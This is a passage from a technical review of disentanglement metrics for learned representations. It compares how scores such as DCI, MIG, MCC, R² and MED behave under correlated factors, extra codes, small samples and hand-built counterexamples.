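Hsu and colleagues introduced InfoMEC along with their autoencoder QLAE. It replaces DCI's importances with information, and Joshi and colleagues class it among the scores that use mutual information. InfoMEC reports modularity, explicitness and compactness separately, so, like DCI, it can show that an encoder is modular but not compact, which a single number such as MIG would not show. Hsu and colleagues used its modularity part to compare QLAE with the VAEs.

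### MCC and R² in identifiability research

Researchers who prove identifiability theorems mostly use scores other than DCI and MIG. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 25 relied on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), nine on R² and two on DCI, while none used MIG.

MCC takes three steps:

1. Compute the correlation between every code and every factor, ignoring its sign.
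2. Match codes to factors one to one, choosing the matching with the largest total correlation.
3. Average the correlations of the matched pairs.

The separate encoder scores 1. The copied encoder also scores 1, because the matching uses only one of the copies. In the packed encoder, the first code has a correlation of 0.89 with size and 0.45 with colour. It can be matched to only one factor, so the best matching pairs it with size and pairs the empty code with colour. The average correlation over these two pairs is 0.45.

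The one-to-one matching affects the score. Mueller and colleagues instead take the best code for each concept and allow the same code to be chosen twice, which would give the packed encoder (0.89 + 0.45)/2 = 0.67. They also split concepts with several values, such as negative, neutral and positive sentiment, into a yes-or-no variable for each value, because a single correlation makes little sense for unordered categories.

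The equivalence class that MCC tests depends on the kind of correlation used. Pearson correlation reaches 1 only if the code is a rescaled copy of the factor, possibly with a constant added. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it also accepts any transformation that preserves or reverses the order. If a factor is normally distributed and the code stores its cube, Pearson correlation gives 0.77 and Spearman gives 1. Pearson correlation therefore underrates a method that is proven to recover factors only up to such transformations.

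R² comes from a linear probe that predicts each factor from all the codes together, and it tests for the affine class. The separate and copied encoders score 1, and the packed one scores (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5. On the rotated circles, R² is 1 and MCC is 0.71. Both results are correct, because R² tests whether the factors exist as directions and MCC whether they exist as individual codes.

The table shows the results for the three encoders, assuming that importance is shared equally between copies and that DCI uses a tree model.

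| Score | (a) separate | (b) copied | (c) packed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| IRS | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| MIG | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| SAP with R² | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SAP with tree accuracy | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Modularity | 1 | 1 | 0 or 0.5 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DCI completeness | 1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| DCI informativeness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MCC | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
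| R² | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The separate encoder gets the maximum on every score except the accuracy version of SAP. The scores differ for imperfect encoders, which include almost all trained encoders.

### What papers report in 2026

The scores from 2018 are still in use. Researchers report DCI for the diffusion and flow models that did best on Shapes3D. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* ranks methods by DCI disentanglement, DCI informativeness, IRS and a measure of independence between codes. It leaves DCI completeness out of the ranking because completeness measures compactness, which is not the same as separating the factors.

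Yang and colleagues report Modularity, MIG and DCI scores for GDLAM, a model that learns codes for a robot's actions from video. GDLAM divides its codes into four groups and is trained to make the groups capture different kinds of change. It scored 0.86 on Modularity, 0.68 on MIG and 0.88 on DCI, while the best of five earlier models scored 0.58, 0.37 and 0.60.

The evaluation used labels, although Yang and colleagues call it "label-free"; only the training did without them. They computed the scores by comparing the codes with seven recorded properties of the robot's movements, six for the motion of the arm's end and one for the gripper. The comparison of Modularity also favours GDLAM, because for the published figure they pooled the information within each group before applying the formula, and counted each earlier model as a single group. A single group that represents all seven properties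 must score badly, however well its individual codes separate them.

The settings also differ from those of Locatello and colleagues. Yang and colleagues estimate information from 5,000 examples, with bins that each hold the same number of values, and use 500 trees for DCI. Locatello and colleagues use 10,000 images for both, and a standard software library's default settings for the trees. A score's name therefore doesn't fully specify the measurement, and the last column below lists what a reader needs to know to repeat it.

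| Score | Property | Inputs | Estimator | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | mixture of several | images that share a chosen factor value | linear classifier | pairs per vector, classifier training |
| FactorVAE | mainly modularity | images that share a chosen factor value | majority vote | batch size, number of votes, cutoff for unused codes |
| IRS | robustness to other factors | labelled images | distances between average codes | distance measure, bins for factors |
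| MIG | compactness | labelled images | mutual information | bins, sampled or mean codes |
| SAP | compactness | labelled images | one small model per code and factor | R² or accuracy, type of classifier |
| Modularity | modularity | labelled images | mutual information | bins, treatment of empty codes |
| DCI | modularity, compactness and explicitness, separately | labelled images | one model per factor, with importances | lasso or trees, size of the model |
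| DCI-ES | as DCI, plus ease of prediction and size | labelled images | as DCI, plus probes of rising capacity | as DCI, plus range of probes |
| InfoMEC | modularity, explicitness and compactness, separately | labelled images | information measures | how information is estimated |
| MCC | match between single codes and factors | labelled images | correlation and matching | Pearson or Spearman, one-to-one or not |
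| R² | linear recovery from all codes | labelled images | linear probe | split into training and test data |

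## Why the scores rank models differently

Scores that disagree about a hand-made encoder could still rank trained models in the same order, in which case the choice of score would hardly matter. Locatello and colleagues tested this by ranking the VAEs from their large study under each score and correlating the rankings.

Most of the rankings correlated strongly on dSprites and its versions with coloured shapes or a *Scream* background, but only mildly on the other datasets. The Modularity score often disagreed with the rest, and IRS did too, to a lesser extent. BetaVAE and FactorVAE agreed closely, as one would expect, because both hold a factor fixed. The close agreement between MIG and DCI disentanglement is more surprising because MIG measures compactness and DCI disentanglement measures modularity.

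These differences can change which model someone chooses. Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 β-VAEs on Cars3D and another 36 on SmallNORB, combining six values of β with six numbers of codes. Many pairs of scores ranked the models in only loosely similar orders, and some in nearly opposite orders. Even scores designed to measure the same property could rank different models higher.

### Two models in opposite order

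Locatello and colleagues visualize a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I, both trained on Shapes3D, by changing one code at a time and decoding the result. The factors look about equally well separated in the two models. If anything, the DIP-VAE-I is slightly better, since one of the FactorVAE's codes also alters the object's shape a little. But the FactorVAE's MIG is twice as high (0.66 against 0.33), while the DIP-VAE-I has the higher DCI disentanglement score (0.94 against 0.77).

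A family of encoders in Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, shows how such a reversal can happen. There are two factors, colour and size, with one bit of entropy each, and three codes. One code carries a bits about colour and nothing about size, another carries a bits about size and nothing about colour, and the last carries b bits about each. Applying both rules to this table of mutual information gives

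MIG = |a − b| and DCI disentanglement = a/(a + b).

| Encoder | a | b | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| informative codes, some mixing | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| noisy codes, little mixing | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.95 |

These values of a and b nearly reproduce the scores of the Shapes3D pair, though the real models may differ for other reasons. MIG falls when the best code for a factor carries little information about it. DCI depends only on how each code divides its information between the factors, so the noise in the second row's codes doesn't affect it. BetaVAE and FactorVAE give both encoders a perfect score.

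### The rule and the table

Two scores can rank models differently because they use different kinds of factor–code table or because they condense the table into a score by different rules. Locatello and colleagues separated these causes by applying every rule to every kind of table. On the same table, the rules from MIG, SAP and DCI completeness ranked the models very similarly, and the rule from DCI disentanglement agreed with them less, as expected from their definitions.

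However, when each score was computed from its usual table, MIG agreed better with DCI disentanglement than with SAP. This was because SAP's entries came from a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that here predicts a factor by placing cuts on a single code. The SVM gave small but noticeable entries to many unrelated pairs of codes and factors, which Locatello and colleagues attributed to chance correlations and trouble fitting the cuts.

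The table's entries also depend on whether they are computed with boosted trees, as in DCI, or with mutual information. To compare the two methods, Locatello and colleagues linked a code to a factor wherever the entry exceeded a threshold, and recorded the thresholds at which factors became connected through a shared code. In the Shapes3D model with the best DCI score, boosted trees linked object colour most closely with object size, while mutual information linked wall colour most closely with viewing angle. Someone trying to repair that model would therefore focus on different factors depending on which method they used.

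Changing the table while keeping the rule also changed the models' ranking, by an amount that depended on the dataset. The MIG and SAP rules were less sensitive to this change than the DCI disentanglement and Modularity rules.

The strong agreement between scores on dSprites may be due more to the models tested than to the scores themselves. Locatello and colleagues found that their VAEs tended either to match codes and factors one to one or to mix several codes with several factors, and seldom copied one factor cleanly into several codes. Modularity and compactness are both high in a one-to-one encoder and both low in a thoroughly mixed one, so the two properties have little chance to diverge when few models copy factors.

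Some of the disagreement is sampling error. When Locatello and colleagues computed every score twice with 10,000 labelled examples, each score's two rankings were nearly the same, but with 100 examples they were much less stable. The FactorVAE and IRS rankings were the most stable, followed by those from DCI disentanglement and MIG. Carbonneau and colleagues measured error in the scores rather than the rankings, and found that most scores computed on 1,000 examples were close to their values on 100,000.

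### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows what the correct score for a trained network would be, so Carbonneau and colleagues did not train one. Instead, they drew eight independent factors from uniform distributions and used a formula to compute the codes from them.

One experiment added noise by setting each code to (1 − α)z + αn, where z is its factor and n is random. As α rises, explicitness should fall, but modularity and compactness ideally should not, since each code still depends on one factor. The scores based on mutual information dropped quickly, because noise moves values into neighbouring bins. BetaVAE, FactorVAE and DCI were more robust, but some of DCI's robustness was illusory. At α = 1 the codes are pure noise, yet DCI with a lasso still gave them more than 0.3 for both modularity and compactness. The lasso sets most of its weights to zero, and the few left by chance look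 like clean links between a code and a factor.

Their test of nonlinearity kept the codes noiseless and one-to-one but bent the relation between code and factor into a steep tangent curve:

c = 1000^(0.25 − α) tan(ω(z − 0.5)) + 0.5,

where ω is chosen so that c still runs from 0 to 1. At α = 1, the code changes very slowly for most values of the factor and very fast near the ends. If the evaluator sorts it into ten equal bins, 97% of the examples land in the middle two. The code then appears to carry about 1.1 of the factor's 3.3 bits, and MIG gives a perfect encoder about 0.32. A random forest has no such difficulty, because its splits depend only on the order of the values.

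In another test, each code mixed its own factor with the next one. When the two factors had equal weights, the BetaVAE score was still perfect, because fixing each factor reduces the variation in a different pair of codes. Several other scores fell to zero, as they would if every code mixed all eight factors. DCI's rule distinguishes these cases, because a code split evenly between two of eight factors gets 1 − log₈ 2 = 0.67, while one split evenly among all eight gets 0.

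The final experiment used a perfect encoder but hid some of the factors from the evaluator. The Modularity score, MIG-sup and IRS all fell, although the encoder had not changed. This is a serious weakness in these scores when they are used on real photographs, because any list of factors leaves something out.

### Counterexamples

Sepliarskaia and colleagues looked for counterexamples to two requirements: a score should be high for every encoder that has the property it measures, and low for every encoder that lacks it. Of BetaVAE, FactorVAE, DCI, SAP and MIG, only MIG met both.

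For FactorVAE, they used three normally distributed factors and three codes that each mix all of them:

c₁ = 0.5z₁ + 0.4z₂ + 0.5z₃
c₂ = 0.4z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0.5z₃
c₃ = 0.4z₁ + 0.4z₂ + 0.6z₃

The encoder scores 1 on FactorVAE, which only requires each factor to have a slightly larger effect on its own code than on the others. Fixing z₁ removes 38% of the variance of c₁ and 24% of the variance of each other code, so c₁ reliably varies least. The same happens with z₂ and c₂, and with z₃ and c₃. An encoder in which every code copied one of two factors at random scored 0.997 on BetaVAE.

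SAP fails because it relies on linear regression. If a factor is uniform between −1 and 1 and its code is the factor's fifteenth power, the encoder is perfectly compact, but the R² is only 93/289, or 0.32. SAP can also be too high. An encoder with codes z₁, z₂ and z₁²⁵ + z₂²⁵ scored 0.98, because linear regression captures little of the third code's dependence on both factors.

The objections to DCI are weaker. The first example has eleven factors and eleven codes, with each code giving 80% of its importance to one factor and 2% to each of the other ten. Sepliarskaia and colleagues consider the resulting disentanglement score of 0.60 too low, but a score well below 1 seems defensible when a fifth of each code's importance goes to the wrong factors. In the second example, one code represents its factor well and the other is nearly useless, yet the disentanglement score is 0.96 because DCI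 gives the useless code little weight. DCI's informativeness score is designed to detect this problem, so the example is an argument against reporting disentanglement alone.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues tested MIG only as a measure of compactness, so it passes even though it gives a perfect score to a single code that represents both colour and size. Their proof also applies to exact mutual information, but evaluators estimate it from bins, and the tangent curve shows how far that estimate can be from the true value.

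### Entangled models with high scores

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Sha and Lukasiewicz, 2024) describes two further ways the usual scores can mislead. One is that most scores match each factor to its best code separately, so two factors can be matched to the same code. Suppose pictures show blue or yellow squares and circles. The first code is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles and 0 or 1 at random for the rest, so it predicts colour and shape with 75% accuracy each. The second code is noise, yet MIG is 0.19.

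If the second code now predicts shape with 70% accuracy, the encoder has improved, because it has begun to give shape its own code. But MIG falls to 0.13 because the gap for shape shrinks. Mahon and colleagues show that DCI and SAP fall too. They recommend assigning a different code to each factor, as MCC does, and choosing the assignment with the highest total mutual information.

The other problem is that some information appears only when codes are read together, as with the coin flip and its sometimes reversed copy. If two such codes jointly reveal a size that a third code already stores cleanly, most scores don't detect that the pair also contains it.

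Mahon and colleagues propose one score for each problem. Single-neuron classification (SNC) predicts each factor from its assigned code alone and rescales the accuracy so that guessing gives zero. Neuron knockout (NK) trains a small neural network on all the codes and another on all except the assigned one:

NK = accuracy with all codes − accuracy without the assigned code.

NK measures how much accuracy drops when a factor's assigned code is removed. A large drop means that the factor's information was mostly in that code. In the 2023 version of their paper, Mahon and colleagues report that a β-TCVAE trained on Shapes3D scored 20% on SNC and only 8 percentage points on NK, although a network given all its codes was 99.9% accurate. PartedVAE, a later method, scored much higher when given some labels, with 68% on SNC and 42 points on NK.

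They interpret the small drop as evidence of entanglement, and they may well be right. But NK would also be low for an encoder that stores colour in two identical codes, because removing one copy loses no information. NK therefore measures compactness as well as mixing, so it is not enough on its own for someone who considers copies harmless.

### A thousand codes

The VAEs in the large study had ten codes each. Many networks have hundreds or thousands, and the scores that seemed to agree on the VAEs disagree on those networks. Cao, Nai and colleagues (2022) showed this in *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* using BYOL, a method that trains an encoder to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same image. They gave BYOL 1,000 codes and compared it with the six types of VAE on SmallNORB.

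| Score | Best VAE, 10 codes | BYOL, 1,000 codes |
|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| FactorVAE | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| MIG | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| SAP | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| MED | 0.26 | 0.08 |

BYOL beats every VAE on the first three scores but is far behind the best VAEs on the others. Cao and colleagues argue that extra codes raise the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores by making it more likely that one code happens to identify the fixed factor. A high MIG or SAP score requires one code to stand out from all the rest, which is harder when there are more codes.

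That explanation of the low MIG and SAP is incomplete. Cao and colleagues' appendix says that they used PCA to reduce BYOL's 1,000 codes to ten before computing these two scores. BYOL's MIG therefore measures ten weighted sums of the codes, and PCA may have mixed factors that were separate in the original codes.

The test of untrained networks is more convincing. On dSprites, a randomly initialised encoder with 1,000 codes scored 0.83 on BetaVAE, 0.61 on FactorVAE and 0.20 on DCI disentanglement, while a trained DIP-VAE-II with ten codes scored 0.82, 0.59 and 0.12. A network that has learned nothing shouldn't beat any trained model at separating factors, even DIP-VAE-II, which was the weakest VAE on that dataset by all three scores.

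Cao and colleagues proposed MED, in the last row of the table, as a replacement. It computes the mutual information between each code and each factor, divides each value by the total for its factor, and then applies DCI's disentanglement rule. The random encoder scored 0.04 on MED and the DIP-VAE-II scored 0.15. For a model with 1,000 codes, MED took under 20 seconds, while DCI with boosted trees took over 14 hours.

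DCI disentanglement and MED can differ enormously. Suppose one code stores colour, another stores size, and 998 others store the average of the two. Boosted trees tend to rely on a few codes, so they could predict each factor from the code that stores it alone and ignore the rest. DCI disentanglement would then be close to 1, while MED would be 0.002 because it counts all the codes. Both scores are valid, since MED describes the whole latent space and DCI describes the part that a predictor needs. That part may be all that matters to someone who has labels and can pick out the two single-factor codes.

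Cao and colleagues also computed scores using only the two or three cleanest codes for each factor. On dSprites, this raised BYOL's MED from 0.31 to 0.54, compared with 0.36 for the best ten-code VAE. The selection uses the labels, so the higher score shows that clean codes exist among the thousand but doesn't show that they can be found without labels.

### Proposed remedies

Carbonneau and colleagues recommend reporting modularity, compactness and explicitness separately, as the designers of DCI did in 2018. They also recommend repeating the measurement to show its spread and giving results for each factor, because one badly represented factor and a slight weakness in all of them can give the same average. They consider DCI with a random forest the best score overall. The forest needs careful tuning, since overfitting makes the explicitness score too high and the other two scores too low.

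This advice has the broadest support of any remedy, in that several groups other than DCI's designers have looked for cases where the score fails, and its faults are well known. The worst is probably that it gives larger codes higher scores, which reporting three numbers doesn't correct.

Locatello and colleagues also favour DCI's rule, and suggest applying it to two tables, one from boosted trees and one from mutual information. The results for BYOL are a good reason to do so. DCI and MED apply the same rule to these two kinds of table, but one ranks BYOL above the VAEs and the other ranks it below, so a researcher who saw both scores would know not to trust either alone. Agreement between the tables would be harder to interpret, because both could be wrong in the same direction.

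The newer single scores have had less scrutiny. Sepliarskaia and colleagues proposed 3CharM, which Carbonneau and colleagues call DCIMIG. It takes the gap between each code's best and second-best factor, keeps the largest gap for each factor, sums these, and divides by the factors' total entropy. Sepliarskaia and colleagues proved that 3CharM passes both of their own tests, but Carbonneau and colleagues found that it is sensitive to noise and gives a perfect score to encoders with two or four copies of every factor. The perfect score for duplicates follows from the design, which requires only a clean subset of codes, but it means that 3CharM cannot measure compactness.

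MED has had one outside test, in which Mahon and colleagues left certain combinations of shape and size out of the training data, then measured how well a classifier reading the models' codes recognised them. Across three datasets, MED's correlation with this accuracy was 0.57, the same as MIG's, compared with 0.85 for SNC and 0.72 for NK. On Shapes3D alone, the correlation was only slightly higher for SNC (0.85) than for DCI completeness (0.82). Mahon and colleagues saw no point in calculating separate correlations for the other two datasets because the models did so badly on them. The evidence for SNC and NK comes from Mahon and colleagues, who designed both metrics and chose the task.

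*Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (Julka, Wang and Granitzer, 2024) introduces EDI, which is designed to measure all three properties of disentanglement without bins. EDI divides the information that one code carries about a factor by the information that all the codes carry together. A code's score is the largest of these ratios minus the root mean square of the others, so every additional factor in a code lowers its score, whereas MIG-sup subtracts only the second largest. The paper reports better results than existing scores under noise and nonlinearity. But it estimates the information by training a small neural network, so a researcher who uses EDI has to choose training settings instead of bins.

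## How factor correlation, code size and sample size distort the scores

Most tests of these scores have used independent factors, a handful of codes and thousands of labelled examples. Someone who evaluates a large model on real data may have correlated factors, thousands of codes and a few hundred labels. Joshi and colleagues varied all three conditions. They computed the codes from the factors by formula instead of training a network, so any wrong result comes from the score.

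They ask four things of a score:

1. Correlations between the factors do not change the score if the encoder stays the same.
2. The score is 1 if the codes recover every factor that can vary independently, and lower if they miss one.
3. Extra codes do not change the score if the encoder recovers the factors equally well.
4. Codes that have nothing to do with the factors score about 0, however many codes and examples there are.

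| Score | Correlated factors | Missing factors | Extra codes | Random codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| R² | passes | partly | fails | passes |
| DCI disentanglement | partly | partly | fails | partly |
| MIG | fails | fails | fails | partly |
| T-MEX | partly | fails | fails | partly |

T-MEX is a newer score for factors that depend on each other. No score in the table meets all four requirements.

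### Correlated factors

Correlation can lower the score of a perfect encoder. Suppose circles are large or small and dark or light, with each value equally common, and nine in ten large circles are dark while nine in ten small ones are light. One code holds the size and another holds the shade. Because of the correlation, the size code also carries 0.53 bits about shade. MIG subtracts this from the 1 bit the shade code carries about shade, which gives 0.47. Modularity is 0.72, and MED, which applies DCI's rule to mutual information, is 0.07. In Joshi and colleagues' tests with at least five factors, MIG for a perfect encoder fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99.

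Correlation can also raise the score of an encoder that mixes factors. Let z₁ and z₂ have variance 1 and correlation ρ. A code az₁ + bz₂ then has a correlation with z₁ of

(a + bρ) / √(a² + b² + 2abρ).

When ρ is close to 1, the two factors are nearly identical, so almost any weighted sum of them is nearly a copy of both. An encoder that rotates the factors by 30 degrees produces the codes 0.87z₁ + 0.5z₂ and 0.87z₂ − 0.5z₁. The table lists the MCC for this encoder and for two larger rotations.

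| Rotation | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 40 degrees | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 45 degrees | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The encoder in the first row is the same throughout, but when the correlation between factors is 0.99, its MCC is almost as high as a perfect encoder's. Joshi and colleagues state as a proposition that, for an encoder that mixes factors linearly, MCC tends to 1 as the correlation approaches 1 or −1.

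The last row is a counterexample to the proposition. At 45 degrees the second code is the pure difference (z₂ − z₁)/√2. Its correlation with z₂ is √((1 − ρ)/2), which tends to 0, so MCC tends to 0.5. For ρ approaching 1, the proposition must therefore also require that no code's weights add up to zero, and for ρ approaching −1, that no code weights the two factors equally. Joshi and colleagues discuss one exception, in which two codes both store the same sum, but they treat it as degenerate. The 45-degree rotation, however, is an ordinary invertible encoder. The 40-degree row shows that when a code is close to a pure difference, MCC starts to rise only at very high correlations.

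*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that MCC reaches 1 for an encoder that stores one factor separately and mixes two others. By the formula above, MCC approaches 1 only as the two mixed factors become perfectly correlated. If they are independent and the encoder mixes them in equal parts, MCC is 0.80.

For correlated factors, Joshi and colleagues recommend R². It passes their test because a linear probe can undo any invertible linear mixture, whatever the correlation. For the same reason, R² gives the rotated circles and the aligned ones the same score, while MCC and DCI disentanglement score them differently. With ten factors, however, even moderate mixing brought DCI disentanglement close to zero, so its score could not separate a mixture that keeps all the information from a useless encoder.

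### Encoders trained on correlated data

In those tests the encoder stayed fixed, but a network that learns from correlated data may also learn different codes. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models to study this. They took image sets with independent factors and resampled them so that two factors, c₁ and c₂, occurred together with probability proportional to

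exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²),

where α puts both factors on the same scale. A small σ keeps the pair close to a diagonal line, which makes the correlation strong. For each setting they trained 180 models, using the same six VAE methods as the large study by Locatello and colleagues.

They also prove that a VAE with an independent prior cannot match such data exactly and keep the factors apart. If each code depended on one factor and determined it, independent codes would imply independent factors, but the factors are correlated. This result goes further than the impossibility theorem for independent factors, which shows only that separated codes fit the data no better than mixed ones.

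A model can make its codes independent by mixing correlated factors. For example, if two normally distributed factors each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are independent, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. The trained networks learned something similar. In the Shapes3D model with the best DCI score, one code followed the diagonal along which object size and viewing angle rose together, and another code ran across it. These are roughly the codes of the 45-degree rotation, the exception to the proposition about MCC. So although correlation can inflate MCC for a hand-made mixture, MCC would probably underrate this kind of mixture if measured on the correlated images.

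Träuble and colleagues scored how hard each pair of factors was to separate using the codes. Higher scores mean more mixing. The last column gives the median for pairs they left uncorrelated.

| Images | Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Independent | Other pairs, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | object size, viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites | orientation, horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
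| MPI3D | two arm joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and modest on the other two, where the VAEs separated these factors less well to begin with.

A score for the whole encoder can hide a pair of factors that are mixed together. Shapes3D has six factors. If four codes each capture a single factor and the other two each divide their importance equally between the same two factors, those two codes score 1 − log₆ 2 = 0.61 each, but DCI disentanglement is still 0.87. Träuble and colleagues found that the standard scores, computed over all factors, did not reveal this mixing.

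The mixture was fairly easy to repair with a little extra information. One method used labelled images to find the two mixed codes, fitted a linear regression from these codes to the two factors, and replaced the codes with the predictions. With 100 labels, the score for the strongly correlated pair on Shapes3D fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15. This method works less well for unordered factors such as colour, which need a nonlinear model. Training on pairs of images that differ in one factor worked even better and often gave a perfect DCI score, even though the pairs followed the same correlation and so changes in the correlated factors were usually small.

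*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) instead changes the training objective, so that every combination of code values must be possible, however rare, but the codes need not be independent. If size and shade range over a square, codes aligned with them also fill a square, but codes rotated by 45 degrees fill a diamond. The diamond's missing corners are combinations of code values that never occur, which shows that the codes mix the two factors. The paper reports relative improvements of over 60% under various correlations. The method depends on rare combinations of factors appearing in the data, and in the strongest setting of Träuble and colleagues, some combinations had practically no chance of appearing.

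*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains a model so that recombining the codes of different images gives valid images. This approach also avoids assuming that the factors are independent. On Shapes3D, its DCI score was 0.84 with independent factors and about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs. The drop is smaller than the spread between the three seeds (0.105 with independent factors). This is encouraging, but DCI for the whole encoder is not the right score to show that the model separated the two factors in each correlated pair.

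### Missing factors and extra codes

To test the second requirement, Joshi and colleagues took ten independent factors and kept only some of them, each in its own code. MCC was 1.0 even when only one code remained, because it averages only over matched pairs. R² was close to the share of factors that remained, as it should be.

DCI disentanglement fell steadily, although the same paper proves that it should stay at 1. The proof assumes that a factor that no code predicts adds nothing to the table of importances. But common software for tree ensembles scales the importances for each factor to add up to 1, even if the trees predict nothing. A missing factor then adds a total importance of 1, spread over codes unrelated to it. With five of ten factors missing, this alone would lower the score from 1 to 0.35. So whether the score falls when a factor is missing may depend on how the software scales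 importances.

Dropping a factor from the codes loses no information if the remaining factors determine it. When one factor was the cube of another, nine codes for the ten factors still gave R² and DCI scores near 1, because the probes could predict the missing factor from the codes. When the missing factor depended on two others together, as voltage does in an electrical circuit, the probes failed and the scores fell. The codes still contained the information, so a more flexible probe or more data should raise these scores. Neither would help MCC, which leaves the missing factors out of its calculation.

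The scores moved in opposite directions when there were more codes than factors. Joshi and colleagues built one encoder in which every code was a weighted sum of five independent factors. As they raised the number of codes per factor from 1.5 to 10, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80, although every code was still a mixture of factors.

Having more codes probably raises the score because a larger collection of random mixtures contains some that are nearly pure. Boosted trees rely mostly on these. Among eight random mixtures of five factors, the one closest to a given factor typically has a correlation of about 0.75 with it. Among fifty, the correlation is about 0.9. This improvement comes from the number of codes and would appear without any training, so comparing a dictionary of 50 directions to an encoder with 8 codes gives little evidence about which method separates factors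 better.

Another encoder represented each factor with its own group of codes, such as its sine and cosine, so no code mixed factors. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to 0.65 with ten, because MCC matches each factor to only one code, and each code held less information about its factor as the number of codes grew. Of the extra codes, only rescaled copies left every score unchanged.

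### Random codes

Scores can also rise by chance. If none of m codes has anything to do with a factor, each will still have some small correlation with it in a sample of n examples, typically about 1/√n. MCC looks for the best match, and the largest of m such correlations is roughly

√(2 ln m / n).

Joshi and colleagues derive this as an approximate lower limit on the MCC of random codes when there are many more codes than factors. This limit does not agree with the rule they recommend, which is that MCC is unreliable once m/n reaches 0.1.

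| Codes m | Examples n | m/n | √(2 ln m / n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 4,096 | 400 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 1 | 0.06 |

Random codes would reach an MCC of about 0.2 in the first row, which satisfies the rule, but only 0.06 in the last row, which violates it. For a language model with 4,096 codes and 400 labelled examples, the ratio is a hundred times the permitted value, but an MCC of 0.6 would still be far above chance.

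In their appendix, Joshi and colleagues argue that the ratio between m and n is what matters because the formula contains m and n but not the number of factors. This shows that the number of factors hardly matters, but not that m and n matter only through their ratio. In the formula, doubling n has a much larger effect than halving m, although both change the ratio equally. The appendix also lists one value of the formula for each ratio, such as 0.48 for a ratio of 0.5, but these values are correct only for ten codes.

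The ratio rule fits their measurements. With as many codes as factors, random codes had an MCC of about 0.3 at a ratio of 0.1, 0.5 at 0.2, 0.83 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 1. These figures are surprisingly high. At a ratio of 0.5, with ten codes, ten factors and twenty examples, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so ten matched pairs could hardly average 0.83. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to small samples, but that does not seem enough to explain it.

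One possible explanation is that their software fits a regression from the codes to the factors before computing the correlations. A regression with m random codes explains about m/n of a factor's variance in the examples used to fit it, which gives correlations of 0.32, 0.45, 0.71 and 1 at the four ratios. If this is right, the ratio rule applies to scores that fit a weight for every code without testing the fit on new examples. The formula applies to scores that choose the best of many codes. Either way, their experiments used at most 200 codes, so the rule has little direct support for language models.

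Some scores stay too high even in large samples. DCI with a lasso gave pure noise a score above 0.3 in Carbonneau and colleagues' test, which used 20,000 examples. Joshi and colleagues computed MCC with the randomized dependence coefficient (RDC), a correlation that detects nonlinear relations, and found that its scores stayed inflated as the sample grew. Cross-validated R², computed on examples each probe was not fitted to, stayed near zero throughout.

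The safest remedy is to measure the chance level directly instead of relying on a rule of thumb. An evaluator can shuffle the factor labels among the examples and recompute the score with the same codes. Shuffling destroys any relation between codes and factors but keeps the number of codes, the number of examples and the correlations among the codes. This takes little computing time unless the score itself takes hours to compute.

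*Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) includes a baseline encoder that returns the same vector for every input. It is perfectly modular, since no code depends on more than one factor, but it carries no information, so a modularity score is not enough on its own. Cao and colleagues compared their models with an untrained network, which does respond to its input. This comparison shows how much of a score comes from the architecture and the number of codes, and how much from training.

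Too few examples can also make a score unstable without raising it. In Joshi and colleagues' tests with five factors, MCC stabilized at about 100 examples in most settings, while DCI needed 500 or more. With 50 examples, R² for codes that were nonlinear functions of single factors had a standard deviation of about 0.35, and MIG returned no value.

### Scores for dependent factors

When factors are correlated, as the colour and type of fruit are, a fairer test is whether a code for colour carries any information about type beyond what the colour itself gives. Two recently proposed scores are based on this test.

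Yao and colleagues proposed T-MEX, the test-based measurement exclusivity score, for cases where factors influence one another. The evaluator lists which factors each code should depend on, then runs a statistical test on every pair of code and factor to check whether the code still depends on that factor once all the other factors are known. T-MEX is the number of test results that differ from the list, so 0 is the best score.

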